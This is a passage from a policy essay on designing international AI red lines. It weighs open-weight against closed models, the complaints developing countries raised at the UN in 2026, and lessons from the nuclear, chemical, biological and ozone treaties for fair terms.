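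By AISI's tests, the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

For people who worry about misuse, a lag of months between closed and open-weight models means that a closed laboratory's safeguards protect the public only briefly. If a closed model learns to break into power stations in January and the lag is six months, a model that anyone can download will be able to do it in July. AISI treats the interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed model can repair their systems. Restricting closed models alone would provide little more than this preparation time.

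The same lag reassures people who worry about concentrated power, because a customer who finds the best closed model too expensive can get an equally good open one within a few months. A ban on open release above a set capability level would change this. Suppose an open developer is three months behind when its model reaches the forbidden level, and it has to stop there while the closed laboratories keep advancing with their safeguards in place. A year later it is fifteen months behind, and the lag keeps growing.

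If every developer faced the same ceiling, by contrast, open developers would catch up with the closed laboratories within months, and their lower prices would make them formidable competitors. Such a rule might therefore suit Moonshot better than Anthropic.

### Designs that would reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is a behaviour line, which bans an act rather than a capability. If the rule forbids agents from copying themselves onto other people's computers, a developer may still publish an agent that is able to do this, and whoever runs it has to prevent it. Open and closed developers are then in the same position. This works for companies and hobbyists, because a government can find and fine them. It won't deter a terrorist with a downloaded model, who is already willing to break the law.

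Applying the same tests to open and closed models comes closest to a compromise between the two sides. Amodei wants mandatory tests, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. The AI Frontiers commentary would accept, if necessary, requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and explain their decision in writing. The remaining disagreement is about what happens when a model fails. Under the rule the commentary would accept, the developer could apparently still release the model, while a red line would have to forbid its release.

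"Equal" can also mean two things. Testers could remove the safeguards from both models and compare their underlying abilities, which treats developers alike but fails closed models that are safe in practice. Or they could test each model in the form a criminal could get, which means the open model without its safeguards and the closed model with them. The second test measures the danger better but restricts open developers more. To be fair, it should also count the chance that someone steals the closed model's weights, since the signatories are right that closed systems can be breached.

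The rule would also have to specify whose models must be tested. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the AI Frontiers commentary, and nobody could test them all. Testers could instead try hard to make the original model dangerous by retraining it and, if they failed, exempt versions that other people made with little additional training. The original developer would then bear the cost of testing once. If better training methods kept knowledge of dangerous viruses out of the weights altogether, users would have no safeguard to remove, and open models could pass the same test as closed ones.

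A milder alternative to a ban is a delay, such as letting open developers release an ability only after a closed model has offered it for twelve months. Open developers currently trail closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, so they would have to wait another five or six. They would stay a year behind, but the gap would not grow. Defenders would have that year to repair software, which would help a lot if users installed the repairs. The twelve months would need to start when a laboratory first finds the ability in its own tests, because otherwise a company could postpone its competitors' releases by keeping its best model private. A year is probably too short for abilities in biology.

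The last option is to forbid a release only if it adds more than a certain amount of risk to what people can already obtain. This spares a developer whose model only matches existing open models. But each release can raise the starting point for the next one. If the rule allowed each model to raise the danger by 10 percent, seven successive releases could nearly double it without breaking the rule. Drafters could instead compare new models with those available on a fixed date, but if a country outside the treaty later released a powerful model, developers inside would still have to withhold models that added no further risk. A scheduled review could raise the starting point after such a release, provided that the parties did not also raise it to account for their own releases.

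The design of a red line should depend on the danger. For self-copying agents, banning the behaviour itself would address most of the risk while barely restricting open developers. For hacking, the same tests for open and closed models, plus a delay before release, seem better than a permanent ban because defenders can use the time to prepare. If tests show that a model gives serious help with biological weapons, a ban on releasing its weights is easier to justify, though it would favour closed laboratories. A treaty could reduce that advantage by requiring those laboratories to give vetted outside researchers access to their models on fair terms.

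## The concern that prohibitions would freeze the gap between rich and poor countries

If red lines favour the laboratories that already have the best models, they also favour the countries where those laboratories are. Several developing countries said something like this at the United Nations in September 2026. The speakers made three different complaints, though commentators tend to quote them together. Some said other countries were writing the rules without them. Others said they lacked AI, or the chips and electricity to run it. A few feared restrictions that would stop them from building what richer countries already have.

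Only the fear of restrictions is a direct objection to red lines. Poor countries' exclusion from the negotiations is a reason to change how red lines are negotiated, and these countries would be short of chips even without a treaty.

### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to arguing that prohibitions would freeze the gap. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, he told the Security Council on 23 September that Pakistan took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, meaning to slow work on the most advanced systems, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

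According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar warned that existing divides would worsen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. It isn't clear which restrictions he meant. They could be future bans on capabilities or existing US limits on chip sales.

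Dar wanted some limits on AI. In the same speech he said that humans must stay in control of limiting the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, which went further than most ministers did that week. He disputed who should decide, and said that this "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

The rule he feared resembles a limit that applies only to newcomers. If the limit applied to everyone, Pakistan could keep building until it caught up with the United States. So his warning is a good argument against an unequal red line, but not against an equal one unless the leading countries get to interpret it for themselves.

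### Nigeria on paranoia and India on its own models

The next day, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, read the General Assembly a statement from President Bola Tinubu that said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The passage doesn't mention any prohibition, although that line sounds like a rejection of red lines. Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which Tinubu blames much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between people, then describes Nigeria's investment in broadband and research and invites the world to work with its young entrepreneurs.

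Tinubu compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's. This is a reasonable argument against banning capabilities, but it also fits well with banning uses, since countries forbid stabbing and still allow knives. It is less helpful for loss of control, because it assumes that a person controls the tool.

*Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed a right for each nation to develop its own models, "consistent with its national goals and priorities". Read literally, that right leaves no room for an international red line on capabilities, because only the country's own goals limit it. Jaishankar probably didn't mean it so strictly, since he mentioned no ban and elsewhere in the speech complained about trade, saying that "market denial"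 was undermining the Global South's right to industrialise.

Earlier that week he had warned that AI must not create new divides, and India had urged developing countries to raise their concerns through existing platforms, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). India has not opposed all rules. One of its diplomats told the Security Council in 2025 that AI standards should address risks as well as promote innovation (George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). India seems mainly to want to avoid depending on foreign models, which would conflict with a red line only if the line forbade a model that India wanted to train.

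### Lack of access and exclusion from the rules

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, did not want today's digital divide to become "tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide". He asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said almost the same thing and backed a proposed fund to help countries build their AI capacity. Neither was talking about prohibitions. A country can agree to every proposed red line and still receive all the training and equipment Rahman asked for.

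Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa had 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. By those figures, the average person outside Africa has about 22 times as much computing capacity as the average African. The minister also said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing AI, so he wanted both more access and more limits on what foreign companies may do.

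Other speakers were more concerned with who makes the rules. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to receiving standards that developing countries had not properly helped to write, and said they could not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Malaysia's foreign minister, that the Global South hosts data centres while others make the decisions. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI would affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

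Mottley's test concerns how states agree on a rule, so even a strict prohibition could pass it. A red line that the General Assembly negotiated over several years would probably satisfy her, but the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November would not, even if Barbados agreed with all of it.

| Government | What it asked for | Does this concern prohibitions? |
|---|---|---|
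| Pakistan, September 2026 | Pacing that does not hold latecomers back | Partly, since it warns of "restrictions" without naming them |
| Nigeria | A technological future free of "paranoia" | No, though it suits use lines better than capability lines |
| India | A right to develop its own models | Not directly, but it could conflict with a capability line |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | No |
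| DR Congo | Funds for capacity and a part in setting standards | No |
| Barbados | Rules that every state could shape | Only with how states agree on them |
| Malaysia | Partnership in innovation | No |

### Prohibitions that developing countries want

Some of the same governments have asked for bans. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). He was speaking mainly about military applications, but also said AI must not become a "technological monopoly". In November 2026 Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Council nuclear decisions must remain under human control and AI must never target nuclear command systems, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI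 guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

Pakistan's requests for bans are consistent with its warning about gatekeeping, because Asif and Shah wanted to forbid particular uses of AI, while Dar worried about restrictions on developing it. A latecomer may also want a ban because it is weaker. If it expects a richer neighbour to build better autonomous weapons, an equal ban on them takes more away from the neighbour. Asif complained that in the recent conflict between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Pakistan has a security reason to want a ban on autonomous weapons, just as the United States has a security reason to resist a ceiling on its models.

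Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, also called for a global framework to limit the harm done by a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power over the rest of the world". He cited slavery and gunpowder as inventions that stronger powers had used against Africans. On that view, the danger is that the strong face too few prohibitions.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, saying that a common legal framework was long overdue. A convention could contain red lines, although he did not propose any. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, by contrast, opposes any regulation of AI in advance. Their disagreement shows that the Global South has no single position on red lines.

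Campaigners from developing countries have been more specific than most ministers. According to Third World Network, two civil-society coalitions urged a global moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. Without the ban on sales, companies in rich countries could keep exporting spyware that their own governments would not let them use at home. But a moratorium would also stop governments in developing countries from buying spyware that some of them want.

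### China's position and its new organisation

China says that it speaks for countries with less AI. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the September meeting that AI belongs to all humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he defended each country's right to choose AI technology, products and services based on its needs and the market. He attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and said they especially harm the development of small and medium-sized states. *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), a report in the business daily 每日经济新闻, adds the sharper charge that such blocs help a few powers to monopolise technology and pursue digital hegemony.

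Neither report says that Fu named the United States, but the description fits the American controls on advanced chips, which another Chinese official had called "high fences" a year earlier. One country imposes those controls on others, so Fu's criticism doesn't apply to a red line that binds the United States and China equally. He also accepted limits on military use. He opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, and said that humans must always keep the final decision. The reports mention no limit on capabilities.

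China's main offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Fu described it as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. Pakistan is a founding member, and Dar called it a concrete step towards developing AI "for good, and for all". Members can take part in its discussions and perhaps get some help with AI, but neither speaker presented it as a body that would forbid anything or inspect anyone. China proposed and hosts the organisation, and membership does not guarantee an equal say.

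China's sympathy for latecomers is limited because it is itself an incumbent. Germany's foreign minister said that companies in only two major countries hold most AI patents, and China is surely one of them. A right to choose products most benefits countries that have products to sell. In July, the state newspaper Global Times gave a similar gloss to a Chinese position paper that the foreign ministry had described as being about governing cyberspace. The newspaper's headline was *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026).

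The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a company in Lagos can run one without asking anyone's permission. Fu encouraged open-source development as a way for countries to contribute jointly to technological progress. A red line on capabilities that covered open releases would restrict one of the best things China offers developing countries, so Beijing has commercial and diplomatic reasons to oppose it, whatever it thinks of the danger.

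### The New Delhi Declaration and the American offer

India tried to make access the main subject of AI diplomacy when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit's New Delhi Declaration promotes wider access to AI through voluntary initiatives and prohibits nothing. The United States and China both signed it, probably because it committed them to so little. A list of red lines would have been much harder to agree on.

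The declaration describes the spread of AI as a task that countries share, whereas the American export programme that Kratsios promoted at the same summit sells AI to other countries. Buying may well be better for a hospital that needs a working system next year, since the programme offers a product and a loan.

But the American offer does little for a country that wants to be independent. The US government advises against full self-sufficiency, while Jaishankar wants countries to have their own models. Malaysia's foreign minister asked that developing countries be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", which reads like a reply to both the American programme and the Chinese right to choose products.

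Customers also depend on the seller's government. Foreign governments had no vote when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, or when it moved in November to restrict chips in overseas data centres, which affects the host countries. This is the gatekeeping that Dar warned about, and it has happened without any international red line. A treaty might reduce this gatekeeping if it replaced one government's decisions with rules that others had helped to write.

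### Which red lines a latecomer could reach

A prohibition can freeze the gap only if it forbids something that a latecomer would otherwise build, and most of the proposed red lines don't. One example is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which no country needs for its clinics or schools. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as this ban.

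| Red line | Could a latecomer reach it soon? | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Only if it has nuclear weapons | Very little |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, since drones are cheap | A weapon, though its rivals give it up too |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Yes, by buying the system | A means of policing its people |
| Unauthorised self-copying | Yes, with an agent built on a downloaded model | Almost nothing |
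| Systems that people cannot shut down | Probably not by its own efforts | Nothing it is likely to want |
| Recursive self-improvement | No | A possible short cut to the frontier, later on |
| A low limit on training computation | Yes | Its own large language models |

The red lines that a country behind in AI could reach soonest mostly concern weapons and policing. A government may resent losing those uses of AI, but it can't easily argue that the loss sets back its development.

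The last row is different. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets such a limit at 10²⁴ operations. A common rule of thumb for the computation that training takes is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. Suppose a country wants a national model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit.

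Many middle-income countries could afford to train such a model. Assuming a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $9 million. Staff, data and failed attempts could multiply that several times, but the total would still be within their means. Under the same assumptions, a training run that reached the treaty's limit would cost only $1.4 million.

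The treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs starting at 10²² operations. A run of that size would cost about $14,000, so a university department could need permission from the coalition led by the United States and China. Existing models would stay in use, including American and Chinese ones trained with far more computation than the limit allows. Here Dar's fears are almost entirely justified, since a few governments would decide who could train models and the countries already ahead would keep what they had. Scher and colleagues could answer that a higher limit would not prevent superintelligence. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, countries that are behind might accept the limit anyway, but those countries would have good reason to ask for a larger part in running the system and for access to the models that others kept.

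A country doesn't have to train a model from scratch, though. It can download an open-weight model and adapt it to its own languages and needs, which costs much less. A red line could take this option away even if it didn't apply to the country. If a treaty banned the release of open weights above some capability level, the ban would bind laboratories in Beijing or California, but a ministry in Dhaka that used their models would be unable to download the more capable versions. Paid access to closed models would only partly make up for this, because the seller could withdraw that access.

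### Chips, money and time

Shortages of electricity, connectivity and skills hold back most latecomers to AI far more than the Global Call's red lines would. The World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix these shortages, according to Dunya News. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 percent larger over the next decade under the right conditions.

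These forecasts are far apart. A century of growth at 2 percent a year makes an economy seven times as large. The World Bank's figure looks more like an aspiration, and a finance minister would be wiser to plan with the IMF's. But both depend on things like power lines and training, which a ban on self-replicating agents doesn't affect. Even if red lines cost the region a quarter of the IMF's gain, its economy would be only about 1 percent smaller after ten years than without them. That would hurt poor people, but less than the lack of reliable electricity does.

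A lasting prohibition may matter more to latecomers as they improve. Suppose a red line forbids a capability that costs $1 billion to reach, and a country can now spend $10 million on its best model. If its budget doubles every year, it will reach the line in about seven years. If the cost of the capability also halves every year, it will take less than four. The line is irrelevant to that country this year because nobody there could cross it, but it might become relevant before the end of the decade.

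A red line that applies equally to all countries will have stopped the leaders at the same point by the time a poorer country reaches it, so the length of the ban doesn't freeze the gap by itself. Grandfathering could freeze it, and so could licences that newcomers can't get.

Latecomers could shorten the wait by working together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes compute coalitions, groups of countries that pool computing resources. Ten countries with $10 million each could train a $100 million model that none could afford alone. The red lines would then matter to them sooner, so they have reason to insist now on the terms for licences and existing systems. They have some leverage. DR Congo and South Africa both tied AI to their critical minerals at the General Assembly, and an agreement that every state is supposed to accept needs the latecomers' signatures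 too.

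## What nuclear, biological, chemical and ozone treaties show about equal terms

Countries without a dangerous technology have negotiated bans on it before, and the terms they got varied widely. Under the main nuclear treaty, they accepted worse terms than the countries that already had the bomb. The biological and chemical treaties ban the same weapons for everyone, and the ozone treaty gave poorer countries extra time and money. These differences suggest which clauses of an AI treaty should worry countries that are behind in AI.

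### The nuclear bargain, article by article

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sorts countries by date. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualified. India first tested a device in 1974, so it can join only as a state without nuclear weapons. The treaty's text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets these terms for the two classes:

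| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to get them | Must not make, acquire or seek help in making them |
| III | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept inspections of all their nuclear material |
| IV | A right to peaceful nuclear energy | The same right, and a claim to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge |
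| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same duty |
| VIII | Each can block any amendment | Can block one alone only while on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | The same |

Countries without nuclear weapons make a firmer promise than the five nuclear-weapon states do. They agree not to acquire the weapons when they join, and inspectors check that they comply. The five promise to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline and no inspectors. The other countries once had some leverage, because Article X called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty would continue. They lost it in May 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

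The five have since shown little urgency. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that they worked together at the treaty's review conference in May 2026 to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft final document. The conference still ended without agreement, largely because of a dispute between the United States and Iran. It was the third in a row to end that way. For the first time since 1972, the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their arsenals, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*.

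### India's objection and the treaty's defence

India never signed the NPT. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, explained why in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), published a few months after India tested five nuclear devices that May. He objected to a system that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots", and asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognized nuclear powers safer. He noted that American weapons protected America's allies, while southern Asia and Africa had no such protection. He wrote that India would accept either disarmament or equal security for everyone.

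Security concerns, as well as inequality, led India to test. Singh called national security India's "lone touchstone". China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, and he accused it of helping Pakistan build one. But he also said that India could have lived with an undeclared nuclear option if the 1995 extension had not made the five countries' arsenals legitimate for ever. By his account, the treaty's unequal terms helped push India into openly possessing the bomb. However, Singh was an adviser defending his government's tests, so he had reason to blame someone else, and India might have tested even under a fairer treaty if China had kept its weapons.

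Defenders of the treaty reply that countries without nuclear weapons gain from each other's promises not to acquire them. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the London think tank BASIC, calls this a logic of collective security, but adds that these countries also expected the five to pursue disarmament. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

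The number of nuclear-armed countries matters because any two of them could fight a nuclear war. Today's nine form 36 pairs, and forty would form 780. This is a fair answer to Singh's question about Indian hands, since a bomb can make its owner safer and still make the world more dangerous. But the same is true of bombs held by the five countries the treaty allows to have them, so this argument doesn't justify letting those countries keep theirs. No one knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty, because American protection also gave many of them a reason not to.

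One nuclear treaty does set equal terms. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans them for every party, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Its members recently agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Equal terms are much easier to agree on when the countries with something to give up stay away. The September 2026 call for mandatory testing of frontier models has the same weakness, because neither the United States nor China signed it.

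### Weapons that no party may have

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bind all parties on equal terms. No party may develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, and those that had them had to get rid of them. Under the chemical convention, each owner pays for destroying its own stock. The United States was the last country to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in July 2023. By then, owners had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

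India was an original party to both conventions, and Singh presents this as part of its commitment to "nondiscriminatory" disarmament. It then declared a stock of chemical weapons and finished destroying it in 2009. So India, which had refused an unequal ban, gave up weapons it held when the terms were equal. This is only moderate evidence that equal terms were the reason, because chemical weapons would have done little to deter a nuclear-armed China, so India was giving up less.

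Under the chemical convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit declared sites in all member countries, following common rules. The biological convention has no inspectors, because years of talks about an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A country that suspects another of making biological weapons can complain to the UN Security Council, where the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining, which left countries that obeyed the ban worse off even though its terms were the same for every member.

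### Complaints about supplier groups

Equal terms also didn't give every party equal access to goods that have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol is used in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas, and a fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich countries, has coordinated export licences for such goods. Iran and other developing countries have long called this discriminatory. The biological and chemical weapons conventions both protect trade for peaceful purposes, yet members of the group can refuse to sell to a country that has joined both. In 1992, as negotiators were finishing the chemical convention, the group's members promised to review their controls, with the aim of removing them for parties in full compliance. The group still exists, and India joined it in 2018.

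The same argument continues over nuclear trade. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), made on behalf of a large group of mostly developing countries, calls peaceful use part of the "grand bargain" behind the NPT. It objects to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, including those imposed by "non inclusive" export control regimes. It also asserts each country's right to the full fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium.

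Suppliers can reasonably point out that the NPT itself forbids selling nuclear material to countries without the bomb unless inspectors can monitor the material, and that enrichment plants can produce fuel for reactors or for bombs. Where a treaty has no inspectors, as with biological weapons, refusing a sale may be one of the few precautions available.

But suppliers decide whom to trust, and they haven't always been consistent. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 2008 they exempted India from the group's rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. India gained access to nuclear trade without joining the treaty, while countries that had given up nuclear weapons to join still faced restrictions. The Non-Aligned Movement says in its statement that it is "deeply concerned" that some countries outside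 the treaty have obtained nuclear technology, though it doesn't name them.

An AI treaty could lead to the same dispute over chips. Even if Pakistan accepted every red line and opened its data centres to inspectors, the United States could still refuse to sell it advanced chips. A treaty that contained only prohibitions would give Pakistan no grounds for complaint.

### Later deadlines and a fund

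Developing countries got better terms in the Montreal Protocol. Rich countries had used most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and China and India would not join without financial and technical help. They had bargaining power because their growing use of refrigerators could have undone other countries' cuts.

Under the first concession, set out in Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person each year could delay compliance by ten years. The treaty's earlier wording also capped its use at 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay. For China, which had about 1.1 billion people in 1990, that cap came to roughly 330,000 tonnes a year.

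The second concession was the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991 and pays developing countries' extra costs of compliance. Its budget grew from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026, the Fund reports. According to the Multilateral Fund (2025), its committee had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects by mid-2025, and these had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of production and consumption, slightly more than planned. The tonnes are weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone. That comes to about $8,600 a tonne, although some of the money went on later work to reduce other gases. Since there is no comparison group, we can't tell how much developing countries would have cut without the money.

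The Fund's current work is on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the earlier chemicals but warm the climate. For this work, it can pay for new equipment, lost profits, displaced workers and patent royalties. Small firms can get more per kilogram than large ones. Some of this money may end up with the big incumbent producers, because negotiators refused to make them license their technology. The committee that spends the Fund's money has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. In 2025, its members included China, the United States, Togo and Lesotho.

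The Fund's rules on HFCs also have a cut-off date. Factory capacity counts for funding only if it existed by 1 January 2020, or 2024 for some countries, so nobody can build a factory just to be paid for closing it. The NPT's date had the opposite effect, because it rewarded countries that had acquired nuclear weapons early.

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets for HFCs, and that developing countries' production and consumption of these chemicals have fallen since 2023.

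The money is less secure than the obligations, though, because governments renegotiate it every three years. Before their November 2026 meeting, an expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over unspent. The Secretariat calls the package adequate, but it is at most 57 percent of the panel's estimate. A latecomer that accepts a permanent AI red line in return for aid should expect to have to renegotiate that aid repeatedly.

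### What makes a prohibition unequal

Five features account for most of the difference between these treaties.

| | Nuclear (NPT) | Biological | Chemical | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give up the forbidden thing | All but five states | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone, with poorer countries later |
| Who keeps existing stocks | The five | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody for long, apart from exempted uses |
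| Who must accept inspections | States without the bomb | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody, since countries report their own figures |
| Who gets the peaceful uses | Everyone by right, but suppliers can refuse | Everyone by right, but suppliers can refuse | Everyone by right, but suppliers can refuse | Everyone, through substitutes |
| Who pays for the change | Mostly each state for itself | Each state for itself | Each owner for its own stock | Richer countries help poorer ones |

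Different terms for different countries can favour the weaker ones. The ozone treaty also has two classes of state, but it gives the weaker class more time and money. A latecomer should therefore ask whom the differences favour and whether they end. The ozone treaty's ten-year delay had an end date, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states' privilege has lasted for more than half a century.

The features also differ in importance. Singh complained mainly about existing weapons stocks, and no fund would have resolved that complaint, because India wanted security from China's weapons rather than compensation. Money worked for the ozone treaty because the sacrifice was mostly commercial. Aid may make up for sales a country loses to an AI red line, but it is unlikely to satisfy a country that thinks the line leaves its rival with a military advantage.

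### How AI red lines compare

The proposed AI red lines range from very equal to very unequal on these features. The table compares two of the Global Call's subjects with the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| | AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Unauthorised self-copying | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give something up | Only nuclear-armed states, in practice | Everyone | Everyone who wants to train a large model |
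| Who keeps existing stocks | Nobody, if no exceptions are written in | Nobody needs an exception, since agents may stay in use if they don't break the rule | Owners of models already above the limit |
| Who inspects | Hard to arrange, because armies guard their command systems | National authorities, with an international body to check them | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Who gets the useful applications | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone with access to the existing models |
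| Who pays | Each army | Companies that run agents, unless governments help | Above all, countries that wanted their own large models |

The ban on AI launch authority reverses the NPT's inequality, because it restricts only the countries with nuclear weapons. The limit on training comes closest to repeating that inequality. It would be fairer than the NPT in one way, since the leaders in AI would also have to stop, whereas the NPT doesn't limit how many warheads the five recognized nuclear states may build. But an international agency carries out inspections under the NPT, while a coalition led by the two countries with the best AI companies would have a stake in every application it judged.

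Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow some remedies directly from these earlier treaties. Leading countries could accept inspections before anyone else, since their laboratories are the most likely to cross a line. The committee that decides who may train a large model could give latecomers half the seats, as the Fund's does. The treaty could also state that a country which passes inspection may buy chips for permitted work. The United States would probably resist that clause, because its chip controls are also meant to preserve its lead.

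A fund for AI could be affordable if it paid only the extra cost of obeying the red lines. Hypothetically, giving fifty countries $5 million a year each for testing and inspection would cost $250 million a year, less than the ozone fund's 2024–2026 budget of about $320 million a year. But Bangladesh and DR Congo asked for skills, technology and computing capacity, which they would lack even without a treaty. Paying for those would be ordinary development aid and would cost far more, though the two countries might not sign without it.

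The ten-year delay is harder to copy because, as with phasing in a red line, even one AI system that nobody can shut down could be too many. A company could also move its training to a country whose deadline had not arrived. A delay would be safer for paperwork requirements, or for a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines.

### Where the comparison breaks down

All four treaties deal with physical things that inspectors or scientists can identify. In the fuel for most nuclear power stations, less than 5 percent of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while bombs usually need about 90 percent. An inspector can measure the difference, so the right to peaceful use has a fairly clear limit. AI has no such scale, since one model may design drugs, repair software and help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. A right to "peaceful AI" would therefore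 be much harder to separate from the forbidden capability, and leading countries would have more room to interpret it in their own favour.

Letting countries keep what they already have would also matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. A frontier model can earn its owner money every day and help its engineers with their next permitted project, whereas a warhead in a silo doesn't make its owner richer. Grandfathering existing models could therefore widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else, while grandfathering warheads mainly preserved one. A promise to give up the models later would also be worth less, because the leaders would have benefited from them for years before keeping it.

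Inspectors also could not easily confirm that a model had been deleted. They can watch chemical weapons burn, but a model is a set of files, and its owner could hide a copy before deleting the original in front of them. Cheating on the ozone treaty can show up in the air, while a secret training run leaves no such trace abroad. At the November meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat, governments discussed a gap between the emissions of one gas that countries report and the amount scientists observe in the atmosphere.

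Cut-off dates would also be riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT set a date that had already passed, and building a bomb took years. If negotiators announced that countries could keep whatever models they had on 1 January 2028, laboratories could spend 2027 racing to finish larger ones. A past date would prevent that race but would still favour the United States and China.

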